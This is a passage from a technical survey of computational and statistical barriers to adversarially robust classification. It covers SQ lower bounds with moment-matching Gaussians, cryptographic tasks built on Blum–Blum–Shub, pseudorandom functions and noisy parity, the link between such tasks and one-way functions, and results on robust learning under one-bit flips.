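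The model excludes Gaussian elimination, which learns parity functions efficiently by treating each labelled example as an exact equation. A learner restricted to averages must in effect try exponentially many candidates. Any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all strings, so a query for how often the labels agree with one parity function returns 1/2 unless that function is the target. The model also excludes algorithms that compare examples with one another. *On the Power of Learning from k-Wise Queries* (2017) mentions the probability that two random examples coincide, which requires a query about pairs.

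Because of these exclusions, lower bounds in this model can be proved unconditionally, without assuming that RP ≠ NP or that one-way functions exist.

### Two distributions that imitate a Gaussian

The construction starts on the real line. The j-th moment of a distribution is the average of x^j. The two simple distributions below share several moments with the standard Gaussian, and all their odd moments are 0, as the Gaussian's are.

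| Distribution | Values | 2nd moment | 4th moment | 6th moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian | all real numbers | 1 | 3 | 15 |
| Two points | −1 and 1, each with probability 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three points | 0 with probability 2/3, −√3 and √3 with probability 1/6 each | 1 | 3 | 9 |

A learner that looks only at the averages of x, x² and x³ cannot distinguish the two distributions from each other or from the Gaussian. But a single sample is enough to identify which of the two distributions it came from, because every point of one is at least 0.73 away from every point of the other.

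The same trick works for any number of moments. The zeros of the m-th Hermite polynomial, when scaled and assigned the right probabilities, match the first 2m − 1 moments of the Gaussian. Bubeck and colleagues use m points for distribution A and m + 1 points for distribution B. The distance between the two sets of points is at least a constant times 1/√m, so it shrinks slowly as m grows.

They then blur both distributions by shrinking each point slightly towards 0 and adding Gaussian noise of variance 1/m². The moments still match, and the densities become smooth and positive everywhere, which the lower bound requires. The noise has standard deviation 1/m, much less than the gap of about 1/√m, so the probability that a value leaves its own side is exponentially small in m.

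### Hiding the difference in a subspace

The task extends from the line to d dimensions using k perpendicular directions chosen at random. An input's component along each of these directions is drawn independently, from A for class 0 and from B for class 1. In all the remaining directions, both classes are standard Gaussian. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016) introduced this construction with a single hidden direction in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*.

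A single hidden direction would not be enough, because it would separate the classes by only about 1/√m. With k directions, an input of class 0 almost always has at least 90 per cent of its hidden components near the points of A, and an input of class 1 has at least 90 per cent near the points of B. Two such inputs, one from each class, differ by about 1/√m or more in at least 80 per cent of these components, so by Pythagoras they are at least a constant times √(k/m) apart. Anyone who knows the hidden directions can therefore classify robustly at a radius of up to half that distance.

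The number of candidates for the hidden subspace is finite, and its logarithm is at most proportional to d, so by the robust sample bound, O(d) examples are enough to find the right one, given unlimited time. A statistical query algorithm can also use those examples by asking about one candidate after another, and the lower bound shows that it can hardly do better.

The reason is that the candidates are nearly perpendicular to one another. Their number is 2 to the power of some fixed power of d, yet a unit vector in one of them has a component of length at most t = d^(−0.49) in any other. If a query examines a direction u when the true hidden direction is v, the distribution along u is A blurred almost completely into a Gaussian. Diakonikolas and colleagues explain that only the low-order moments survive the blurring, and those already match a Gaussian's. If the first m moments match, the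 remaining deviation is of order t^(m+1). For d = 10,000 and m = 3, t is about 0.011, and t⁴ is about one part in 70 million.

Bubeck and colleagues make this precise with a correlation that measures how far two candidate distributions P1 and P2 deviate from the Gaussian density G in the same places:

χ(P1, P2) = ∫ P1(x)P2(x)/G(x) dx − 1.

For two different subspaces it is at most m^O(k) times d^(−cm), for some constant c > 0, and for a subspace paired with itself it is at most m^O(k). When the deviations of many candidates are almost uncorrelated, no single function h can detect more than a few of them. For every other candidate, the oracle can answer with the average of h under a plain Gaussian for both classes, and this answer is correct to within its tolerance.

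Each query thus eliminates only a tiny fraction of the subspaces. If an algorithm stops early, the answers it has received carry no information about the hidden subspace, and its classifier f is no better than a guess. One more query, for how often f outputs 1, shows why. The answer is again the Gaussian average for both classes, so f outputs 1 about equally often on each, and its error rates on the two classes add up to roughly 1.

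### A coordinate that gives the label away

So far the task is hard to learn, robustly or not, but adding one coordinate makes ordinary learning trivial. Bubeck and colleagues put a 0 in front of every input of class 0 and a small number η in front of every input of class 1. The rule "class 1 if the first coordinate exceeds η/2" is then always right. This rule is a linear separator, and standard methods such as logistic regression find one quickly.

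The new coordinate does not help a robust learner. Let f be a classifier for the extended inputs with robust error at most 0.01 at some radius ρ > η, and define g(y) = f(0, y) on the original inputs. If y belongs to class 0, its extended input is (0, y), which f almost always classifies correctly. If y belongs to class 1, its extended input is (η, y), which is only η away from (0, y). For almost all such inputs, f is correct throughout the ball of radius ρ around (η, y), so it assigns (0, y) to class 1. So g is an accurate classifier for the original task.

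An algorithm for the original task can also simulate every query h about the extended task by asking for the average of h(0, y) over class 0 and of h(η, y) over class 1. A fast robust learner for the extended task would therefore yield a fast ordinary learner for the original task, which the lower bound excludes. The argument allows f to take any form, unlike Pitt and Valiant's reductions.

How hard the task is to learn robustly depends on the definition of robustness. If we took "the first coordinate exceeds η/2" as the target, the linear classifier would equal the target everywhere and so, like an exactly learned parity function, would have exact-in-the-ball risk of 0 at every radius.

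### The theorem

Theorem 4.1 puts these pieces together. In the statement below, c stands for positive constants that may differ from line to line. (The paper writes ρ for the margin η and ε for the radius.) For all sufficiently small η and γ above 0 there is a family of pairs of distributions such that:

- nearly all inputs have length at most a constant times √d;
- some classifier has robust error at most 2^(−d^(cγ)) at radius c√(1/γ), and O(d) examples are enough to find one with robust error at most 0.01 at such a radius;
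- a polynomial-time algorithm finds a linear classifier that is accurate but not robust;
- for every radius ρ > η, finding a classifier with robust error at most 0.01 takes at least 2^(d^c) statistical queries, even if every answer is accurate to within 2^(−d^(cγ)).

The precision in the last line is higher than any real learner could achieve. Estimating one average to within 2^(−20) already takes about a trillion examples. The lower bound shows that the algorithm fails even when it is given answers more precise than it could get from any polynomial number of examples.

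A larger γ gives more matched moments but a smaller maximum tolerated radius. The number of matched moments, m, grows like d^γ. The tolerated radius grows like √(k/m), so increasing the number of hidden directions, k, increases robustness. But the factor m^O(k) in the correlation also grows with k, and the argument works only while k is small compared with m log d/log m. At that limit, the radius is about √(log d/log m) = √(1/γ).

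The theorem describes what happens as d grows, and d^γ can grow very slowly. For example, γ = 0.01 gives a radius of 10 times a constant. If d is a million and the unspecified constants are 1, then d^γ is about 1.15, so there would be hardly any moments to match and the theorem would give no useful bound.

### Objections and later results

These distributions would not arise in practice. In one respect they are less contrived than the samples in Pitt and Valiant's proofs, which are built from hard instances, because almost every choice of the hidden subspace defeats the learner. But the family was still designed to be hard. It combines a problem that statistical query algorithms cannot solve with a clue that a tiny perturbation erases. Photographs would resemble it only if almost everything an efficient learner could extract from them were similarly fragile.

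Bubeck and colleagues say the most important open question for their thesis is whether robust learning is computationally hard for natural distributions. They add that there is no agreement on what a natural distribution of images would look like.

A second objection is that an algorithm outside the statistical query model might solve the task. Nearest-neighbour classification, which gives a new input the label of the closest training example, is not based on statistical queries. Bubeck and colleagues reply that the distances from an input to the examples of the two classes have nearly the same distribution, which suggests that this method would need exponentially many examples. The only problems known in 2018 to be exponentially hard for statistical queries but solvable in polynomial time, such as learning parities, involved linear equations over finite fields. This task uses real numbers,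 so they thought an efficient algorithm for it would be "a remarkable breakthrough in SQ theory".

Three years later, a different kind of algorithm solved a closely related task. Diakonikolas and Kane (2021), in *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction*, and Zadik, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering*, independently showed how to find a single hidden direction when the distribution along it is discrete. In the two-point distribution from the table, without blurring, each vector's component along the hidden direction is −1 or 1. Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions satisfy some linear relation, in which multiples of the vectors add up to zero, and their components along the hidden direction satisfy the same relation. A relation with random real coefficients has essentially only one solution in small whole numbers. The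 Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász algorithm, which searches for short vectors in a lattice, finds that solution in polynomial time. The direction can then be found from the components by solving linear equations.

The method does not work on the 2018 task because of the blurring. It tolerates only noise that is exponentially small in d, while Bubeck and colleagues add noise of standard deviation 1/m, where m is at most a small power of d. Zadik and colleagues say that their algorithm fails at noise levels of that kind and does not avoid the known statistical query bounds. There was no such bound for discrete distributions, since the correlation of a candidate with itself is infinite, as Diakonikolas and Kane point out.

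There is also some evidence that noise makes such problems hard for every algorithm. Zadik and colleagues cite a proof that a noisy version of one of the problems they solve is hard if certain standard lattice problems are hard for quantum computers. That problem is related to the 2018 task but not identical to it, so the proof supports Bubeck and colleagues' belief that their task is hard in every sense but does not prove it.

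The robust classifier still withstands only small perturbations. Bubeck and colleagues can raise their radius to nearly √(log d) by letting m grow more slowly than any power of d, but the result then covers only less precise queries. The radius is given as log^0.49 d in the conference version (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2019). For d equal to a million, that is about 3.6, ignoring constants, while a typical input has length 1,000. A change of 1 per cent in the input would therefore exceed what the theorem guarantees.

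The gap remains when distance is measured differently. Applying a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all 1 or −1, spreads each coordinate over all the others, and the theorem then holds for an adversary who may change every coordinate by a small amount. The radii stay the same, and the inputs still have a diameter of order √(d log d).

The separation holds even when the tolerated radius is small, because the learner fails at much smaller radii. But a small radius leaves open whether tasks with a wider gap between the classes are always easy. The 2018 paper raises the question of how large a radius a perfectly robust classifier must tolerate to guarantee that some polynomial-time learner achieves radius 1 with error at most 1/3. The 2019 version adds a second task, built from cryptography, in which the tolerated radius is proportional to √d, the largest possible order. Under a cryptographic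 assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn this task robustly.

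## Classification tasks built from cryptography, and what they would imply

In the Gaussian task, the robust classifier withstands only small changes, and the lower bound covers only statistical query algorithms. Six months later, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues tried to remove both limitations in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (2018) by building the task from cryptography.

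### Random strings against generated ones

The construction begins with a task that contains no secret. Inputs of class 0 are uniformly random n-bit strings, and inputs of class 1 are n-bit strings that a pseudorandom generator G produces from random seeds of n/2 bits. By the definition of a pseudorandom generator, no efficient classifier can tell the two classes apart noticeably better than by guessing.

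Yet a very robust classifier exists, because the outputs of G are so rare. If n is 1,000, G has at most 2^500 outputs, and fewer than 2^469 strings lie within 100 flipped bits of any one of them. So fewer than 2^969 of the 2^1000 strings are that close to an output, and a random string has less than one chance in two billion of being among them. The classifier puts a string in class 1 if it lies within 50 flipped bits of some output. An adversary who flips up to 50 bits of an output cannot change its class, and flipping that many bits of a random string almost never puts it in class 1.

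The four explanations of adversarial examples in the May 2018 paper don't cover this case, so Bubeck and colleagues add another, that a robust classifier exists but no efficiently computable one does. The code of G defines the robust classifier, so nobody has to learn it, but applying it means searching through exponentially many seeds.

### The Blum–Blum–Shub task

The construction needs a generator with a trapdoor, a secret that makes its outputs easy to recognise, so that an efficient classifier exists but is hard to find. It uses the Blum–Blum–Shub generator, which works modulo a Blum integer N whose prime factors p and q are secret. For such an N, every quadratic residue (apart from multiples of p or q) has four square roots, exactly one of which is itself a quadratic residue. The generator turns its seed into a residue x0, then repeatedly takes the root that is a residue to get x1,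 x2 and so on. It outputs the parity of each number in turn.

With the small primes 7 and 11, N is 77. Taking special roots repeatedly, starting from 4, gives 9, 25 and 16, since 9² = 81 = 77 + 4, 25² = 625 = 8 × 77 + 9 and 16² = 256 = 3 × 77 + 25. The parities of 4, 9, 25 and 16 are 0, 1, 1 and 0.

An input of class 1 is a seed followed by the generator's output, and an input of class 0 is a random string of the same length. Anyone who knows p and q can compute the roots from the seed and check the parities. A random string almost certainly fails this check, because each bit has an even chance of matching. If recognising quadratic residues is hard, nobody without the factors can efficiently tell the two classes apart, even though the input includes the seed. More examples do not help, since anyone who knows N can make them by running the sequence in reverse, which takes only repeated squaring.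 Modulo 77, for example, squaring 16 gives 25, squaring 25 gives 9, and squaring 9 gives 4.

With unlimited time, a learner could identify the factors from a number of examples proportional to the length of the key. Adding the label-revealing coordinate from the Gaussian task makes ordinary classification trivial but leaves robust classification as hard as before.

Bubeck and colleagues concluded that this task has an efficient, "maximally robust" classifier, meaning one that tolerates changes comparable to the diameter of the data. They measure changes by Euclidean distance, so flipping k bits moves a string by √k. For strings of n bits, a classifier with a tolerance of order √n therefore tolerates flips in a constant fraction of the bits.

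### What the factors can and cannot do

Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, found a gap in this claim. The robust classifier from the counting argument is not the same as the efficient classifier from the factors. The factors are useful for checking an intact string, but if an adversary flips the last bit of the seed 4, the seed becomes 5, which is not a quadratic residue modulo 77, so the check has no valid seed to start from.

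A classifier that knows the factors can try to undo the adversary's flips by checking every string within a certain number of flips of its input. For strings of 10,000 bits, it must check 10,001 strings if the adversary may flip one bit, about 170 billion for three bits, and about 3 × 10^33 for ten. The number of checks is polynomial in the length of the string for any constant number of flips, but not if the number of flips grows with the length. No one has proved that the efficient classifier can withstand more than a constant number of flipped bits.

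Nobody has shown that the factors are useless against more flips, either. Degwekar and colleagues list this as an open problem. They describe the generator in its forward form, where the string consists of one complete number and single bits. They also list a simpler problem, which is whether someone who knows the factors can still tell the remaining bits from random ones after the adversary deletes that number. They call this a long-standing question in computational number theory. Someone building a hard task can avoid the problem by storing each string in an error-correcting code.

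### Pseudorandom functions inside an error-correcting code

An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a decoder can recover it after some bits have changed. The simplest code writes each bit three times and takes a majority vote, which corrects one flip in each group of three. Better codes turn n bits into m bits, with m proportional to n, and correct any m/8 flips in polynomial time.

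Degwekar and colleagues combine such a code with a pseudorandom function F_k with secret key k. To make an example, they draw a random string x. For class 0 they encode the pair (x, F_k(x)), and for class 1 they encode x with the opposite bit, 1 − F_k(x). They then put the label in front of the codeword.

Ordinary learning is trivial, because the first bit is the label. An efficient robust classifier also exists. It ignores the first bit, decodes the rest, computes F_k(x) with the key, and compares the result with the decoded bit. It withstands m/8 flips anywhere in the string, or 1,000 flips when m = 8,000. But an adversary can defeat every efficient learner with at most one flip, by setting the first bit to 0, because the learner must then predict F_k at an input it has not seen.

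This requires only that one-way functions exist, the weakest assumption in general use in cryptography. The result holds for every form of hypothesis, as do the theorems of Kearns and Valiant. Degwekar and colleagues credit Kearns and Valiant with the version of the task that lacks the code and the extra bit.

The definition of "hard to learn robustly" is demanding. A single polynomial-time adversary, without seeing the classifier, must change the inputs so that no efficiently learned classifier does noticeably better than a coin toss on them. Robustness means low constant-in-the-ball risk, although the paper's introduction defines the exact-in-the-ball version. As with the Gaussian task, the hardness depends on which definition of risk is used.

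One may object that the perturbation contributes very little to the hardness. Degwekar and colleagues themselves say that the hardness comes from the pseudorandom function, and the adversary only deletes the answer. An efficient learner also learns very little about these data, since it cannot reliably produce a new example of a given class even after seeing many.

### Learning parity with noise

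Their next construction avoids both objections. It uses a linear code, the set of all strings that satisfy a list of parity checks. Each check requires an even number of ones in certain positions. The strings have 8n bits, and there are 2n checks. Inputs of class 0 are random codewords, and inputs of class 1 are codewords with every bit flipped.

No single bit reveals the label, but ordinary learning is still easy. With enough examples, a learner can recover the code by Gaussian elimination, then classify new inputs and even generate examples of both classes.

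The adversary flips t positions at random, where t is an odd number slightly below √n/3. For n = 3,600, the strings have 28,800 bits, and t is 19. A parity check that the learner finds by elimination typically involves about half of all positions, so 19 random flips change its result with probability close to 1/2. The *learning parity with noise* assumption is that, given a random linear code, no efficient algorithm can tell a codeword with a few random flips from a random string, by elimination or otherwise. A random string is still random after every bit has been flipped, so under this assumption efficient algorithms cannot tell the perturbed inputs of the two classes apart either.

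The robust classifier uses n secret checks, each involving exactly t positions, with no position in more than t checks. A codeword passes every check, and because t is odd, a codeword with every bit flipped fails every check. Each bit an adversary flips changes the results of at most t checks, so √n flips change fewer than n/3 results. The classifier therefore takes a majority vote of the checks. The paper sets the threshold at n failed checks, which must be a slip for n/2, because there are only n checks. For n = 3,600, t is at most 19, so 60 flips change at most 1,140 results, fewer than the 1,800 needed to change the majority.

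The construction must hide the secret checks inside a code that looks random. It starts with n random checks, then makes n more by adding a random selection of these to each secret check, modulo 2. Under the noise assumption, the sums also look random, so the learner sees 2n apparently random checks. Someone who knows the selections can subtract the selected checks from each sum to recover the secret checks.

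This task tolerates a much smaller fraction of flipped bits than the one built from pseudorandom functions. The number of flips it tolerates grows only as the square root of the length, and 60 flips in 28,800 bits is about 0.2 per cent. With unlimited time, a classifier could withstand flips in a constant fraction of the bits, but random codes are harder to decode than codes designed for decoding.

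The assumption is also stronger than the existence of one-way functions, though cryptographers already base public-key encryption on it. The task gets harder for the learner fairly slowly as n grows. For n = 3,600, the learner could choose 21,600 of the 28,800 positions, assume that the adversary flipped none of them, and solve for the codeword. Each attempt has about one chance in 280 billion of succeeding, so a secure version would need a larger n.

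Degwekar and colleagues give a similar task that uses integers modulo q instead of bits. They consider these tasks more natural than the one with pseudorandom functions, because people studied how to decode noisy codewords long before anyone asked about robust classifiers. They admit that this judgement is subjective. It is also about coding theory, and gives no reason to expect photographs to have the same structure.

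### When no efficient robust classifier exists

In these two constructions, a key makes robust classification efficient. No key helps if F_k is replaced with a function g that is *hard on average*, meaning that on a random input, no polynomial-time program computes it much better than by guessing. Degwekar and colleagues use such a function and otherwise keep the same form of examples, with the label in front. Reading the first bit classifies them correctly, but if an adversary erases it, every efficient classifier does little better than guessing. A robust classifier exists, but it has to decode the string and then compute g(x), for instance from a table with 2^n entries.

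This result requires no unproven assumption. There are far more functions than short programs, so a randomly chosen g is suitable with constant probability. But generating the examples then requires computing g, which is just as infeasible as classifying them robustly. To generate examples efficiently, one can use a one-way permutation f and a bit b(x) that is hard to predict from f(x). Someone who chooses x first can easily encode f(x) together with b(x) or its opposite. This construction assumes that one-way permutations exist.

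An earlier version appears in Nakkiran's *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019), which the joint paper absorbed. Nakkiran concedes that such a distribution is unlikely to occur in nature. He suggests a more realistic version in which g is hard only for the classifiers in use at the time, such as neural networks of a certain size. Robust classification would then be possible, but it would require larger networks than people were training.

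Nakkiran also shows this effect for linear classifiers, without using a hard function. In his example, each coordinate of the input is 1 or −1 and agrees with the label with probability 0.51. With 100,000 coordinates, the agreeing coordinates outnumber the others by about 2,000 on average, so the sign of the sum is almost always the right label. An adversary who may change every coordinate by up to 1/2 can shift the sum by 50,000, which makes it useless as a robust classifier. Nakkiran proves that every linear classifier has at least a constant robust error. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer of 1 and −1 before adding removes the adversary's changes, but makes the classifier nonlinear.

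### Five worlds

Degwekar and colleagues sort the explanations of adversarial examples into five possible worlds, including the possibility added in November 2018. Each task belongs to one of these worlds, depending on what, if anything, prevents robust learning.

| World | Robust classifiers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None exists | The generated images of Fawzi and colleagues |
| 2 | They exist, but none is efficient to compute | Functions that are hard on average |
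| 3 | Efficient ones exist, but learning one takes many more examples than ordinary learning | The task of Schmidt and colleagues |
| 4 | Efficient ones exist and the data are sufficient, but training takes too much computation | Pseudorandom functions in a code; parity with noise |
| 5 | Efficient ones exist, and an efficient algorithm learns them from few examples, though perhaps nobody has found it yet | Two concentric spheres, told apart by the length of the vector |

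The Blum–Blum–Shub task belongs to World 4 if the adversary may flip a constant number of bits. For larger numbers of flips, nobody knows whether it belongs to World 4 or World 2.

Degwekar and colleagues warn that the divisions are coarse. "Efficient" means polynomial time, and a classifier counts as successful if its accuracy is above a large constant such as 99 per cent. A practical problem could meet the definition of World 5 and still need more computation than is feasible.

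### From a hard task to a one-way function

The examples show that Worlds 2 and 4 are possible, given the assumptions, but each has cryptography or a hard function built in. Degwekar and colleagues ask whether tasks in World 4 could exist without cryptography. They prove that any task with a robust classifier that is hard to learn, by their definition, yields a one-way function.

The proof considers the inputs after the adversary has changed them. Suppose that a robust classifier is right on at least 90 per cent of each class, whatever the adversary does. It then outputs 1 on at least 90 per cent of the perturbed inputs from class 1 and at most 10 per cent of those from class 0, so the two perturbed distributions must be far apart. If efficient learners are right on at most 60 per cent of the perturbed inputs, efficient algorithms can barely distinguish the two distributions. A standard theorem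 in cryptography states that two distributions with both properties give a one-way function, as long as an efficient program can sample from them.

The reason is close to the one that Applebaum and colleagues use. Anyone who could invert the program that draws and perturbs the examples could use the result to label them. If the robust classifier is almost never wrong, the perturbed classes hardly overlap, so these labels would almost always be right. The learner could then use the inverter to classify perturbed inputs efficiently, which is impossible if the task is hard to learn robustly.

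The informal version of the theorem is stated for an efficient robust classifier, but this argument requires only that a robust classifier exists. It also requires an efficient way to draw the examples, because a one-way function must be easy to compute. Degwekar and colleagues mention this condition when they outline the proof, but they don't include it in the formal theorem. The argument needs the condition because a random g gives a robustly hard task without any assumption. Without it, the argument would prove that one-way functions exist, which nobody has managed to do.

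Some tasks can also be used for public-key encryption. To send a bit, Bob draws an example from the class with that label, applies the adversary's change, and sends the result. Alice decrypts it with the robust classifier. For this to work, Bob must be able to generate fresh examples, and Alice must be able to create the task together with its robust classifier. The parity task meets both conditions. The proof that it is hard to learn robustly is the same as the security proof of an encryption scheme that Alekhnovich published in 2003. The task with pseudorandom functions doesn't give public-key encryption, because Bob cannot generate examples without the key. A task that comes from nature may not work either, because Alice may have no way to obtain the robust classifier.

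### Whether natural tasks could hide cryptography

Degwekar and colleagues describe the theorem as a win either way, because we get either robust classifiers that are easy to learn or new cryptography. They would find it very surprising if one-way functions, let alone public-key encryption, arose from a natural task such as classifying images. Their interpretation, which they call optimistic, is that when a natural task has a robust classifier, an efficient algorithm can find one, and "we just haven't figured out the right algorithm yet". They and Nakkiran also take human vision as evidence that robust image classifiers exist, so under this interpretation image classification belongs to World 5.

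The theorem applies only when one adversary, fixed in advance, defeats every efficient learner. An attacker may instead look for weaknesses in a particular classifier. Image classification could be hard because every efficiently learned classifier is vulnerable to an attack designed for it, though no single attack works against them all. Degwekar and colleagues do not know whether this weaker kind of hardness implies any cryptography. So even if we accept that images contain no one-way functions, and assume that an efficient program could generate the images, it follows only that no single adversary defeats every efficient learner on them, not that robust image classifiers are efficiently learnable.

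An argument from game theory can close part of the gap. If every classifier has an efficient attack that may query it, then for every time limit T some adversary defeats all classifiers that run within T. But this adversary's running time is a polynomial in T, so the argument gives a different, slower adversary for each larger time limit. That is not enough for a one-way function, which needs a single program with a fixed polynomial running time that resists attackers running for any longer polynomial time.

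There is some empirical reason to take universal attacks seriously. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, recall that inputs made to fool one model often fool others, both in image classification and in attacks on language models. They ask when an attack on each individual model implies one attack on all of them. Their answer for classification uses two definitions:

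- A *transferable attack* sends inputs that every defender within a given size limit often gets wrong and cannot tell from natural ones.
- An *adversarial defence* publishes an accurate model with a rule for flagging suspicious inputs. Every attacker within the size limit either causes few errors or noticeably changes how often the rule flags an input.

Gluch and colleagues measure attackers and defenders by the size of their Boolean circuits. They prove that, for every size S, any classification task that sufficiently small circuits can learn has an attack of size about S that beats all defenders of size well below √S, a defence of size about S that withstands all attackers of size well below √S, or both.

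The proof treats attack and defence as a zero-sum game. The defender scores for labelling inputs correctly and for distinguishing the attacker's inputs from natural ones. Each side has a nearly optimal strategy that mixes only a few circuits, so it fits in a circuit of size about S. If the value of the game is low, the attacker's mixture is a transferable attack. If it is high, the defender publishes an ordinary learned model and tosses a private coin to decide which inputs to flag: those the defender's mixed strategy classifies as the attacker's, or those that strategy and the model label differently.

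A disagreement proves an error only if each input has one correct label. In generative tasks, an input may have many valid answers. Under several cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and colleagues construct a generative task with neither an attack nor a defence when the stronger side's advantage is slightly less than quadratic.

This result does not settle the question about natural tasks, because the attacker may send any inputs, whereas adversarial examples are small changes to natural ones. The guarantees can also be weak. With one choice of constants, the attack causes errors on at least 10 per cent of inputs and changes the flag rate by at most one percentage point. In the alternative case, an attacker against the defence either causes errors on at most 25 per cent of inputs or changes the flag rate by at least 0.005 percentage points, a difference that would take very many inputs to detect.

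The attacker is also larger than the defenders it beats, which is the wrong way round for cryptography, as in the game-theoretic argument of 2019. An earlier paper, *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024), derives a cryptographic object from a transferable attack, but only when the attacker is no larger than the defenders. The object is a pair of distributions that are far apart but that circuits of the defenders' size cannot distinguish. Such a pair would normally give a pseudorandom generator, but Głuch and colleagues caution that it may not here, because drawing from the distributions requires access to examples of the task. Photographs present the same difficulty, because people collect them rather than generate them from a short program.

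Gluch and colleagues also show how to give any classification task a transferable attack, assuming secure public-key encryption. They attach an encrypted bit to each input. In natural examples the bit is always 0 and the label is unchanged, while a bit of 1 reverses the label. The attacker takes a natural input and replaces its encrypted bit with an encryption of a random bit. No efficient defender can detect the change or label the result better than by guessing. The method works for photographs, but the difficulty comes entirely from the attached bit, so it is not evidence that unmodified photographs are hard to classify robustly.

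## Robust learning under an unknown distribution: the effect of one flipped bit

In the tasks built from cryptography, which use constant-in-the-ball risk, the examples contain enough information to find a robust classifier, and the learner lacks only computing time. Exact-in-the-ball risk requires the hypothesis to match the target at every point of the ball. Under this risk, a distribution-free learner can fail because the examples do not contain the information it needs. In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau and colleagues prove this for an adversary who flips a single bit.

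### Two rules that no sample can separate

Suppose the target is either c1, which outputs the first bit of the input, or c2, which outputs the second. Let D produce only strings whose first two bits are equal, with each of the other bits set by a fair coin flip. Every example then has the same label under both rules, so a sample of any size cannot show which rule is the target. This does not matter for ordinary learning, because both rules are correct on every string D can produce.

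Now let an adversary flip one bit. It can change 11 to 01 (leaving out the other bits), which c1 rejects and c2 accepts. Whatever a hypothesis h outputs at 01, it disagrees with one of the two rules there. If R(a, b) is the exact-in-the-ball risk of a when b is the target, then for any h, c1 and c2

R(c1, c2) ≤ R(h, c1) + R(h, c2),

because wherever c1 and c2 differ, h must differ from one of them. In this example the left side is 1, since one flip separates the rules from any starting string. So h has a risk of at least 1/2 against c1 or against c2. The learner's output cannot depend on which rule is the target. If a coin toss chooses the target, the learner's expected risk is therefore at least 1/2, however many examples it sees.

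### Nearly every class fails

The general theorem extends this to almost all concept classes. Call a class trivial if, for each n, it contains at most two rules, and these give opposite answers on every string. One labelled example then identifies the target. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that the trivial classes are the only ones efficiently robustly learnable for every distribution, even if the adversary may flip only one bit. "Efficiently" here means with a polynomial number of examples and no limit on the learner's running time.

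A non-trivial class contains two rules c1 and c2 that agree on some string x and disagree on another string x′. If we change x into x′ one bit at a time, at some step we move from a string z on which the rules agree to a neighbour on which they disagree. The proof uses a distribution concentrated near z. Each bit that either rule depends on takes its value from z with probability 1 − η, where η is smaller than one over any polynomial, and the other bits are uniformly random. In a polynomial sample, there is a good chance that every example matches z on all the bits the rules depend on, so the labels do not show which rule is correct. A fresh input will almost certainly match z on those bits too, and then the adversary can flip one bit to reach a string on which the rules disagree.

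Suppose 100 bits matter and η is one in a million. With probability 0.90, all 1,000 examples match z in every bit that matters, and a fresh input also does with probability 0.9999. If a coin toss chooses the target, any learner has an expected robust risk of at least 0.45.

Gourdeau and colleagues use a distribution that gives every string a positive probability, so the failure does not depend on strings that can never occur. A distribution that always produces z would make the proof even simpler, and no number of examples would then help.

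The proof places no limit on the learner's computing time or the form of its hypothesis, so the theorem would hold even if P equalled NP. By contrast, Pitt and Valiant's k-term DNF formulas become learnable when the hypothesis may be a k-CNF formula, and the cryptographic classes become learnable when computing time is unlimited.

This is consistent with the bound of Bubeck and colleagues, by which a number of examples proportional to log|F| is enough at any radius. Their learner scores each classifier by its robust error on the sample, which it can compute under constant-in-the-ball risk but not under exact-in-the-ball risk, because random examples do not include the target's label at every point in the ball.

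### Smooth distributions and the log n threshold

Under the two-bit distribution, some strings that start with 11 have positive probability, but their neighbours that start with 01 have probability zero. To exclude such jumps, Gourdeau and colleagues use *log-Lipschitz* distributions. A distribution is α-log-Lipschitz if flipping any one bit of a string changes its probability by at most a factor of α. The uniform distribution has α = 1. If the bits are independent and each is 1 with a probability between 1/4 and 3/4, the distribution is 3-log-Lipschitz. Under any α-log-Lipschitz distribution, each bit takes each of its two values with probability at least 1/(1 + α), whatever the other bits are.

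Parity functions are robustly learnable at every radius under such distributions. Two different parities disagree with probability at least 1/(1 + α), so a proper learner with smaller error must return the target itself.

Monotone conjunctions, which are ANDs of unnegated variables, are harder because a learner can be very accurate without identifying the target. Gourdeau and colleagues find that they are efficiently robustly learnable under log-Lipschitz distributions if the adversary flips O(log n) bits. If the number of flips grows faster than log n, no polynomial number of examples is enough, even under the uniform distribution.

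Two conjunctions of 40 variables each, with no variable in common, show why learning fails above the threshold under the uniform distribution. Each is true on about one input in a trillion, so a million examples will almost certainly contain no positive example of either. The rule "always no" has an ordinary error of less than one in a trillion. But with probability 0.56, a random input already has at least 20 of the second conjunction's variables set to 1, and the adversary can set the rest with at most 20 flips. The second conjunction is then true, while the first is almost certainly still false because the adversary has not changed its variables. The risk of one conjunction against the other is therefore at least 0.56, without counting the inputs on which the adversary can make only the first one true. By the inequality above, the learner has a risk of about 0.28 or more against at least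 one of them.

In general, flipping ρ bits can satisfy a conjunction of 2ρ variables on at least half of all inputs, but on average only one in 2^(2ρ) examples is positive. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) use this in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* to prove that for any constant κ < 2 and large enough n, a robust learner needs at least 2^(κρ) examples. This bound is polynomial (n^κ) when ρ = log₂ n, but exceeds every polynomial when ρ grows faster than log n. The threshold therefore comes from defining "efficient" as polynomial, and a learner allowed more examples can withstand more flips.

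Below the threshold, the elimination algorithm for conjunctions succeeds, for one of two reasons:

- If the target is short, the learner finds it exactly. The algorithm deletes a superfluous variable when it sees a positive example with a 0 in that position. If the target has ℓ variables, each draw provides such an example with probability at least (1 + α)^(−(ℓ+1)). When ℓ is of order log n, this is one over a polynomial, so polynomially many examples are enough to delete every superfluous variable. The hypothesis then equals the target and has no risk at any radius.
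- If the target is long, the learner does not need to find it. A random input nearly always has 0s at a constant fraction of the target's variables, more than log n flips can change, so the target rejects everything in the ball. The hypothesis contains all of the target's variables, so it rejects everything there too.

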